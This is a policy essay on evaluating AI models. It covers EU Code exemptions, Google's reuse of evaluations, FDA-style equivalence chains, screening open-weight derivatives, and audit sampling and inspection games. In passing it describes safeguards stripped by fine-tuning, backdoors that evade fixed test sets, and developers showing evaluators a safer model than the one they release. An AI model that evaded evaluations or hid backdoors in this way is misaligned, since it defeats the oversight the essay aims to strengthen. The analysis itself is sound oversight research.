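The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but it doesn't name the benchmarks or specify how many points count as a small gain.

If the model passes, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If it passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates the Code normally requires for a company's most capable models. The developer must still test the model itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the Office's approval before release. The rule therefore saves more work for outside evaluators than for the developer, and it makes a mistaken comparison harder for outsiders to discover.

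The exemption ends if the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. At OpenAI's median pace of one version every 50 days, the developer could release three more versions in that time. If the developer materially changes the new model, it must reassess the risks before releasing the change.

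### When no evaluator is available

The Code also excuses a developer that can't find a qualified independent evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must explain in its report why it had no evaluator, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

This exemption makes the duty depend on evaluation capacity. Suppose independent evaluators can test 15 models a year and developers release 25 that need testing. Ten models could then go on sale without independent tests, and without their developers breaching the Code. Medicines had to wait when the FDA had too few reviewers, but under the Code a shortage of evaluators lets models come out on time without the check.

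Someone who wants fewer models could fairly cite this rule, since ten fewer releases would close the gap. More evaluators would also close it, although the Code limits the work to those with significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and good information security. The AI Office would also have to notice if a developer had searched half-heartedly for evaluators or offered terms that none would accept.

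### How developers compare their models

Developers make similar comparisons under their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum calls them relative capability assessments. The developer runs the same benchmarks on the new model and on one it has already evaluated. If the new model is less capable than one that was safe enough to release without special safeguards, the developer can argue that the new model doesn't need them either. If it is about as capable as one that needed safeguards, the developer can give it the same ones.

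A fair comparison should use the same kind of prompts for both models and test them at a similar stage of development. A model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests even if it scores lower than the earlier model.

The Forum's method is looser than the EU rule because it allows a new model to score moderately higher than the old one if both seem far from a dangerous level. The method is less reliable near that level, where a small gain on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability. Developers may therefore decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a certain improvement or length of time, however safe the model looks.

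Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has relied on earlier evaluations for at least four Gemini models since late 2025:

| Gemini model | Evaluation Google relied on | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 3 Pro | Less capable than 3 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro | No material increase in dangerous abilities |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro, plus new cyber tests | No material increase in dangerous abilities |
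| 3.7 Flash | Its own full evaluation | |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | No material increase in dangerous abilities |

Google released other models in this period, so four out of five is not its overall rate. Other developers may rely on similarity more or less often. Google's own staff did these evaluations, so the time saved was mostly theirs.

Some of these comparisons are easy to accept. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the company's earlier evaluation of a stronger model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives scores that are higher than 3.1 Pro's on only one of the tests Google published for both models.

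Gemini 3.6 Flash is a harder case. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), it scored 49% on a test of long software tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro, and 64% on a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 43%. Machine learning research is one of the risk areas in Google's safety framework. Gaps this large would need a good explanation under the EU rule, though Google may still be right that the model's dangerous abilities had not materially increased, because ordinary benchmarks measure them only indirectly.

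Google built the next model, 3.7 Flash, from 3.6 Flash and gave it a full evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's alert thresholds for cyber abilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the critical levels above them. Earlier Gemini 3 models had already reached the cyber alert threshold, so Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.6 Flash. A full evaluation of 3.6 Flash might or might not have triggered the weapons alert a month earlier.

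### Medical devices cleared by equivalence

American regulators have used a similar method for medical devices since 1976. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) reports that nearly all devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Under FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

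A device that the FDA cleared by equivalence can be the predicate for a later one, so devices can form long chains. A chain can start with a device sold before the system began in May 1976. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that one mesh sold before then had 183 descendants. It identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants, and found no public clinical data for any of the 11 in the FDA's database. The FDA may have seen evidence that it didn't publish.

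The EU Code makes a similar allowance for AI models released before July 2025. The allowance should matter less each year, because a new frontier model will rarely be as weak as one from 2025.

Kadakia and colleagues studied what happens when the predicate turns out to be faulty. They began with all 156 devices cleared by equivalence that were subject to the FDA's most serious class of recall from 2017 to 2021, which is for devices with a high probability of harming or killing patients. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Of the 156 devices, 104 had also served as predicates, for 265 later devices. Devices cleared with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a serious recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

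This association is strong, but it doesn't prove that the later devices inherited their predicates' faults. Some kinds of device may be riskier than others, although matching should reduce that problem. The association also doesn't show that full reviews would have worked better. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those cleared by equivalence. That comparison is misleading because full approval is for high-risk devices. Comparing closely supervised banks with the rest is misleading in the same way.

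A device can still serve as a predicate after a serious recall. US law excludes it only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found that it breaks certain rules. The EU Code is stricter, because a model can't remain a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Eight months after the study, the FDA published its draft advice on choosing predicates. It recommended devices that:

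- the FDA had cleared using well-established methods;
- meet or exceed expected safety and performance;
- have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use;
- have had no design-related recall.

The FDA traced the draft to a 2018 reform plan, so it may not have been a response to Kadakia and colleagues. The agency had first considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but decided that age was a poor guide, since an old implant may have a long safety record and newer software may have better security.

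The advice wouldn't be binding even if finalized, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "under construction". RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in December that industry groups wanted the FDA to withdraw three draft guidances on 510(k) submissions.

### How ten small changes add up

Suppose a fully evaluated model scores 50 on a test of a dangerous ability, and any score above 61 is dangerous. A new version can skip the full evaluation if it scores no more than three points above the model it is compared with. The developer releases ten versions, each scoring two points higher than the last.

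If the developer compares each version with the one before, all ten pass, even though the sixth, at 62, is already dangerous. The tenth scores 70, which is 20 points above the only fully evaluated model, or almost seven times the permitted difference.

The table compares this rule with three others, using six team-weeks for light tests and 28 for a full evaluation:

| Rule | Full evaluations | Team-weeks | First dangerous version to get a full evaluation |
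|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version | 0 | 60 | None |
| The same, plus a full evaluation of every fifth version | 2 | 104 | Version 10 |
| Compare with the last fully evaluated version | 5 | 170 | Version 6 |
| Evaluate every version fully | 10 | 280 | Version 6 |

When the developer compares each version with the last fully evaluated one, version 1 passes with 52 points. Version 2 scores 54, which is too far above the reference, so it gets a full evaluation and becomes the new reference. Every second version after that also gets a full evaluation, so evaluators find that version 6 is dangerous before its release. If only every fifth version got a full evaluation, the developer would release four dangerous versions, 6 through 9, before evaluators reached version 10.

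A fixed reference also makes gradual changes easier to measure. On a test with 100 independent questions, two equally capable models that each get about half right will typically differ by about seven points through chance alone. A two-point gain would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, while a 20-point gain would be clear. The test would need about 5,000 questions to reduce the typical chance difference to one point.

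Google's model cards contain a harmless example of small changes adding up in one direction. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash each refused more acceptable requests than the version before, by 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 percentage points. The total is about 2.2 points, but it is approximate because Google revises its tests between cards.

Periodic full evaluations are still useful when new models are compared with a fixed reference, because light tests can miss changes they weren't designed to measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material increase in dangerous abilities over 3.7 Flash, but the new model did 5.4 points worse on an automated multilingual safety test. Google's reviewers judged the failures overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. A weakness in the safeguards against biological misuse could be more serious, and a comparison of abilities wouldn't reveal it.

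The EU Code probably rules out a chain in which each model serves as the reference for the next. A new reference model must have gone through the full process, and a model whose developer skipped parts of it arguably hasn't. But the Code doesn't state this outright, so a developer could argue that its model had gone through every part that applied to it. The AI Office could settle the question by stating that a model can't become a reference until its developer has completed the skipped parts.

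## Fine-tuned derivatives of open-weight models

The ten versions in that example came from one developer, which could test each of them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can publish new versions of it without any outside test. The EU's one-third rule exempts almost all of these people from a developer's duties.

### How many derivatives there are

By August 2026, people had published 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to a report by the site that Constellation Research quotes. They added roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. At six team-weeks per model, light tests of one day's additions would take 1,080 to 1,260 team-weeks. UK AISI would need five to ten years to run those tests, based on the earlier estimate of its capacity.

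The total depends on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. The narrower count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to the Chinese news story *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026). *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims over 300,000.

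Many derivatives are just the original model in a smaller file. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, equal to almost a fifth of the derivatives. GGUF is a format that lets people run models on ordinary computers, usually in compressed form. Compressed copies probably need less testing than models with new training, though heavy compression may weaken safeguards.

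Most derivatives also have few users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article about the August report, says that 1.5% of the 2.96 million model repositories on Hugging Face (pages that each hold one model's files), or about 44,000, receive 99.2% of downloads. In March, the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. One company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while another's software downloads the same model every time it runs a test. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. One small model that helps software search text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, though it can't hold a conversation or plan a cyberattack. The figures also leave out derivatives that people keep private, which could include the most dangerous ones.

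### What a test of the base model can establish

Evaluators can learn a lot about what derivatives can do by testing the base model. For example, if they want to know whether any derivative could help someone make a biological weapon, they can fine-tune the base model to bring out the relevant abilities and test the result. If their strongest version can't help, a derivative made with similar data and effort probably can't either.

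This upper limit is only as good as the evaluators' attempt. Someone could exceed it with better data, a larger budget, or a better training method found a year later, or by merging the model with another. A test of the base model without fine-tuning gives no such limit, because it measures only the version the developer published.

The limit is more likely to hold if the base model never learned the dangerous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers filtered such material out of the training data. In some, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But an attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also seems to work better for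 whole fields of science than for simple habits, such as refusing harmful requests.

A base model's refusals are weak evidence of how its derivatives will behave. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but it can't recall downloaded copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

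A government deciding whether an open-weight release is acceptable should therefore ask what the model could do with no safeguards. Weeks of expert red-teaming against its refusals would add little to that decision, though they would still help ordinary users of the original model.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two datasets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 pairs from each dataset, none with questions about safety. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance element in training, and saved a copy after each of five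 passes through the data. Together with a follow-up experiment, this produced 150 fine-tuned models.

The researchers then gave the models 440 harmful requests on subjects from hate speech to terrorism, and had another AI model judge whether each reply complied. Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance for both models with both collections.

The results were also unstable. After four passes through Dolly, two copies of the Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Results varied even when the researchers repeated the test on a single model, and generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

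In the follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose much less. This suggests that most of the damage comes from unfamiliar content rather than from fine-tuning itself. A company that trains a chatbot on its customer service records could therefore weaken the safeguards without using any harmful examples.

The compliance score is a crude measure of danger. In one case, the Llama and Mistral models both counted as complying with the same hateful request, but Llama's reply was essentially harmless and Mistral's was highly toxic. Both models are far less capable than frontier models, so their compliance matters less than that of a model with expertise in hacking or biology.

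### Derivatives that people have published

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used 15 public benchmarks to compare eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, all made and published by other people, with the original chat models. The table gives the average change in points on a scale of 0 to 100, with positive numbers showing improvement.

| | Llama versions | Qwen versions |
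|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama averages make derivatives look worse than they were because one of the eight is Meta's base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions and so had few safeguards. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points for harmful requests and 0.6 for cyberattacks.

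Individual derivatives also varied widely around the averages. On harmful requests, one Qwen derivative for coding lost 13 points, while another for operating software tools gained 18. A Llama derivative altered to refuse less lost only 2 points, so either the alteration did little or the benchmarks missed its effect. Han and Takahashi found that a model's stated purpose and safety notes could not replace testing it.

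These twelve models can't show how common unsafe derivatives are, because Han and Takahashi chose them from about 2,700 derivatives of four base models, favouring those with good documentation and deliberately including some unsafe ones. But their results suggest that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can have effects that its maker neither intends nor notices.

### Dividing the work

Evaluators can't treat every derivative as a new model, but they could divide the work like this:

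| Models | Work | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable base models | Full evaluation before release, including versions that the evaluators fine-tune themselves | Government institutes and independent evaluators |
| Popular derivatives | Automated comparison with the base model | Hosting sites such as Hugging Face |
| Derivatives linked to a reported harm | Investigation of the model and its relatives | Hosting sites, with help from institutes in serious cases |

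**Base models.** The full evaluations would take up most of an institute's time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline open models, but most are probably too weak or too old to need one. If five models a year needed a full evaluation, they would take 140 team-weeks at the earlier rate of 28 each. That is at least all of AISI's yearly capacity by the lower estimate and almost two-thirds by the upper one. Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Without it, they can start only when everyone else gets the weights.

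Screening only the popular derivatives would take much less compute. If a hosting site sent Fraser and colleagues' 440 requests to each of the 44,000 repositories that receive almost all downloads, and each reply took 500 tokens, the replies would total about 10 billion tokens. That is roughly a quarter of what AISI might use on cyber tests of a single model. The site would also have to load tens of thousands of models and judge their replies, but it could skip the many that don't generate text.

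Popularity alone would be a bad guide to which models to screen first. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A site could start with the most popular derivatives of the base models that evaluators found most capable. It would have to work quickly, because interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Random checks could cover some of the less popular derivatives, though the results would depend on the sample size.

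The site would also need a rule for acting on the results. If it flagged every model that complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, it would flag one of the two Llama copies above and pass the other. Repeating the test and flagging only large differences from the base model would reduce this problem. Removing every derivative with weaker safeguards than its base model would be too drastic, since eight of the eleven true derivatives in Han and Takahashi's study lost at least some resistance to harmful requests. Showing the test result on the model's page would at least warn people before they used it.

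Such warnings would mainly help people who want a safe model. An attacker can download the base model and alter it in private, or get an unsafe derivative from another site. A fixed set of requests would also probably miss a backdoor, which is deliberately hidden harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

Some repairs could work for a whole family of derivatives. Han and Takahashi calculated a correction from each original chat model and applied it to the derivatives without retraining them. It raised the Llama derivatives' average resistance to harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little effect on harmless requests or general ability. The Qwen derivatives also improved, but with worse side effects. The researchers don't claim that the correction would withstand a determined attacker, and it helps only those derivatives whose users install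 it.

Testers would have to rely on investigations of reported harms for faults that screening missed and for models that few people download. The investigators may need to use derivatives themselves. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the code from the July break-in with closed frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to The AI Wire. The staff finished it with a compressed version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, run on their own computers.

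### Tracing where a derivative came from

If investigators find a backdoor in a derivative, they need to know whether it was already in the base model. If it was, every other derivative may have it too; otherwise, they need to check only the models that descend from the faulty one. A record of which model each derivative was built from could reduce that search from 150,000 models to a few dozen. A hosting site could also use the record to find which base model to compare a derivative with.

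Hugging Face has such records, but they depend largely on what uploaders declare. The gap between its two March totals for Qwen shows how uncertain these records are. Up to 87,000 models carried a Qwen tag but weren't counted as derivatives, and some of those may be derivatives that their uploaders didn't declare. Even for medical devices, where manufacturers must name a predicate, Kadakia and colleagues couldn't trace one for every recalled device.

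Long chains of derivatives are harder to trace. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Alibaba and Google. Many of its models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Someone who fine-tunes one might name only Unsloth as the source, so an investigator would have to go back at least two steps to reach Alibaba. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which gives more people a chance to add harmful behaviour and makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

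Private derivatives and models made by distillation usually have no public record. Better technical methods could help investigators trace a suspicious file when they have no documents. Casper and colleagues list tracing the origin and spread of models among the field's open problems.

Knowing a model's origin also isn't enough to judge its safety. Han and Takahashi measured how far each derivative's internal response to harmful requests had drifted from the original model's. The drift was only weakly related to how much worse the derivative performed overall, and some models that had barely drifted did badly. A model's origin is a good guide to whether it should be tested after a fault appears in a related model, but it doesn't replace the test.

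### Why fewer developers need not mean fewer derivatives

The August report attributes 2.6 times as many derivatives to Qwen as to all of Meta's models, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. If Meta stopped publishing weights and everyone who would have adapted its models adapted Qwen instead, there would be one fewer developer of open-weight models but just as many new derivatives.

A limit on how many models Alibaba could release might not help much either, because other people make nearly all the derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, or about one for every 650 derivatives. If it had released half as many, people might have made twice as many versions of each.

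Fewer base models would still make oversight easier. With five capable open-weight base models a year instead of ten, evaluators would save 140 team-weeks of full evaluations, and each evaluation would apply to more derivatives. Investigators would have fewer possible origins to check. But a fault that evaluators missed in a base model would spread to a larger share of derivatives.

A limit in one country would do less. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. If the US government stopped American developers from publishing weights, people could still adapt Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. Even under a worldwide ban on new open-weight models, people would still have the millions of files that Hugging Face already hosts.

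## What a random or risk-weighted sample can detect

A hosting site that can't test every derivative could test a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the models is faulty and the test always finds the fault. Each model in the sample is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one faulty model = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

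If the test detects only half of the faults in the sampled models, *p*/2 replaces *p*. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty model.

| Share of models that are faulty | Test always finds the fault | Test finds half of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column assumes that every faulty model has a 50% chance of failing the test. If the test can't detect half of the kinds of fault, a larger sample won't reveal those faults.

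The required sample size hardly depends on the number of models, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A site could use the same 299 tests for 30,000 derivatives or 3 million. Having fewer derivatives would therefore save almost no work for someone who only wants to know whether a fault is common.

A sample of 299 models would require automated tests, because UK AISI would need 8 to 14 years to test that many even lightly. In one year, AISI could lightly test 22 to 37 randomly chosen models. If it found no faults, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 8 to 13% of models had a fault its tests could find.

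### Common faults and single exceptions

Sampling is good at measuring how common a fault is. If 30 models in a random sample of 1,000 have weak safeguards, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%. That share of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives would be roughly 3,000 to 6,000 models.

A random sample is very unlikely to find a single dangerous model. If one of the 151,448 derivatives is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.66% chance of including it. Halving the number of derivatives would raise this only to 1.3%. Plant-health inspectors have the same problem with rare pests. The North American Plant Protection Organization warns in its guidance that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below a certain level with a known degree of confidence.

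Even a low fault rate can allow an enormous number of faults. Anthropic set aside about 472 million transcripts as harmless when it searched for break-ins by its models. At ten minutes each, someone could read a random sample of 2,995 of them in about 500 hours. If all of those were harmless, the reader could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the rest were harmful. That could still leave up to about 472,000 harmful transcripts.

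### Testing riskier models more often

Evaluators can find more faults by choosing which models to test according to expected risk. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 derivatives and its risk score marks 1,000 as high-risk, perhaps because they come from a very capable base model. Of the high-risk models, 10% are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The site can run 200 tests, and a test always detects a fault if the model has one.

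| How the site chooses | Tests of high-risk models | Tests of other models | Faulty models found on average | The same, if 3% of the others are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 180 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| In proportion to expected risk | 105 | 95 | 11.5 | 13.4 |
| High-risk models only | 200 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Testing only high-risk models finds the most faults, but it can't reveal a mistake in the risk score. In the last column, the risk score doesn't account for a new kind of fault, and the other 9,000 derivatives include 270 faulty models instead of 90. A site that tests only high-risk models still finds 20 faulty ones and has no reason to suspect the score is wrong. A site that samples in proportion to risk would test 380 of the other derivatives over four rounds and find about 11 faulty ones instead of the 4 it expected.

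The second site can also estimate the total number of faulty models. It tests about one in 95 of the lower-risk models, so it counts each faulty one it finds as 95. Each faulty high-risk model counts as 9.5.

The US tax agency, the IRS, selects some tax returns for audit by risk score and about 15,000 a year at random, although the random number has been falling. It uses the random audits to train the risk score and to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested different selection rules on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the largest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

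Critics of random tax audits object that they burden honest people. That objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a site can test a file without bothering its maker, and stronger for audits inside companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question AI developers' staff to check that they understand research done largely by AI. If staff would fail on a quarter of projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to select projects by warning signs when failures are rare, but still choose some at random. Auditors could drop a project selected for its warning signs if it looked safe after a first check, but they would have to complete the random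 audits.

If auditors sample models in proportion to use, the same formula applies, but *p* is the share of use that involves a faulty model. If they find no faulty model in 299 draws, probably less than 1% of use is affected. This helps protect ordinary users, but it is less useful against an attacker, who needs only one copy of a model. A model that accounts for one in 100,000 downloads would have only a 0.3% chance of being in the sample.

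### The formula for missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses random samples to check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from civilian plants. Its formula works like this:

1. Inspectors set the amount they want to be able to detect. For plutonium, the IAEA treats 8 kg as significant.
2. They divide this by the average amount in a container and round up. The result, *D*, is the smallest number of containers someone would have to empty.
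3. If they check *n* of *N* containers, the chance of missing all *D* empty ones is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*.
4. They set this equal to the chance of failure they will accept, *β*, and solve for the sample size: *n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)).

IAEA (1982), a technical manual, describes a plant with 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, inspectors need to check 48 containers. (The manual doesn't round *D*. Rounding it up to 22, as the IAEA does now, gives 46.) To have the same chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg of uranium from 12,000 containers holding 20 kg each, they need to check 470, or about 4%.

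Taking less from each container makes each theft harder to detect, but someone who removes only a fifth of the uranium from each has to tamper with 375 containers instead of 75. Inspectors with an instrument precise enough to detect the loss then need to measure only 96. Spreading the theft over different parts of the plant doesn't help the thief either. In the manual's three examples of taking the 1,500 kg from seven groups of containers, the chance of escaping detection stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

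The IAEA often accepts a lower chance of detection than 95%. Its usual levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would require inspectors to check 4, 12 and 36 of the plutonium containers respectively. The actual chance can be lower still, because an inspector may select an empty container and fail to notice that it is empty.

The formula gives small samples because a bomb needs material from many containers. A dangerous AI model can be a single file, so *D* is 1. A 95% chance of finding it then requires testing 95% of the files, or 143,876 of the Qwen derivatives.

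Sampling could work much better for the chips used to train models. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,500 of them for a forbidden training run, roughly the earlier estimate for a 100-day run. Checking 29 chips at random would give inspectors at least a 95% chance of finding one that was used in the run. But they would need a reliable way to tell what a chip had been used for, and the company would have to declare all its chips.

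### Adjusting inspection to past results

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept batches of parts. They test a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many faulty items. The US military developed the best-known system during the Second World War to avoid inspecting every piece of ammunition.

The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plans for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 when the buyer tolerates about 1.5% of items being faulty. The last two columns can be calculated from the sample sizes and limits.

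| Inspection | Items tested | Faulty items allowed | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% faulty | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99.8% | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 96% | 12% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99.8% | 76% |

According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a summary of the international standard, a supplier moves to tightened inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five accepted batches in a row, but five failures under tightened inspection stop the process. A supplier with a long good record moves to reduced inspection, which ends after one failure. The latest edition of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also lets buyers skip inspecting randomly chosen batches from suppliers with consistently good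 results.

AI evaluators could run fewer full tests for developers with good results. If a developer's last five minor updates had passed, evaluators might fully test only a random sample of its next ones. This would save evaluators time and give developers a reason to find faults before evaluators do.

ISO intends its sampling method for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process. A new frontier model often has different training and new abilities, so its predecessors' record is weaker evidence about it than a factory's last five batches are about the next one. The method is better suited to routine fine-tuned versions. It also lets some faulty items through, which is reasonable when the fault is excessive refusal but not when it is help with biological weapons.

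### When a penalty deters

A sample that misses most faults can still discourage developers from cheating. A developer that cares only about money will comply if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If skipping safety tests saves $10 million and the fine is $40 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to make skipping them unprofitable on average. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the condition for cases where a cheat who gets caught also loses the gain. The chance then has to exceed 10/(10 + 40), or 20%.

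Suppose auditors can check five randomly chosen models a year and always find any cheating in them. With twenty models, each has a 25% chance of selection, so by the first formula the fine has to exceed $40 million. With ten models, the chance is 50% and any fine above $20 million is enough. Having fewer models would therefore strengthen deterrence, but a larger fine would too, without requiring anyone to withdraw a model. If review is voluntary and there is no fine, developers who cheat risk only their reputation.

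Repeated audits help when a fault persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of detecting a particular deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three. If the model is already on sale, users would be exposed to the deficiency until an audit detected it.

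Nuclear inspections have a good record at the sites they cover. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert material but never did. Deterrence may explain this record, but some states also had secret facilities, where inspectors could not sample containers.

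### Inspection games

The simple condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors also respond to how people behave. Inspection games are mathematical models of this conflict. Avenhaus uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the checks waste money. If they check nobody, passengers stop paying. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act partly at random:

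- share of passengers checked = fare ÷ fine
- share who don't pay = cost of a check ÷ fine

In an invented example with a €3 fare, a €60 fine and checks that cost €1.50 each, inspectors check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers travel without paying.

A larger fine can lead to fewer checks. In Avenhaus's example, if the fine doubles, inspectors need to check only 2.5% of passengers. Cheating also falls, because the transport company keeps the fines. When the inspector gains nothing from a larger fine, raising it reduces checking in the model but not cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models AI systems that audit other AI systems, discusses this "paradox of penalties". A law that required a minimum number of audits would avoid it, since auditors couldn't respond to higher fines by checking less.

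Inspectors should keep secret whom they will check, even if everyone knows how often they check. In Munich, fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors, whereas the model predicts they should cover all of it. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting a plant with plutonium, but it can make some routine inspections without notice.

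In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer knows which model the evaluators will test and when, so a dishonest developer could submit a safer version than the one it plans to sell. Evaluators could deter this by buying access through ordinary customer accounts and testing released versions at random times. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models unannounced audits of a different duty, removing people's data from trained models. In this setting, the company has to decide how thoroughly to remove the data before it knows how closely the auditor will look.

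### Where deterrence fails

Detection doesn't deter a publisher whom nobody can identify or punish. A hosting site can delete the account and the model, but the publisher can open another account. Deterrence also does little about accidental faults, such as safeguards that weaken during harmless fine-tuning, though it can encourage developers to look for them.

Some harms are larger than any penalty a company could pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion considers a release with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. If it expects to earn more than that from the release, it has a financial reason to go ahead. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies will be.

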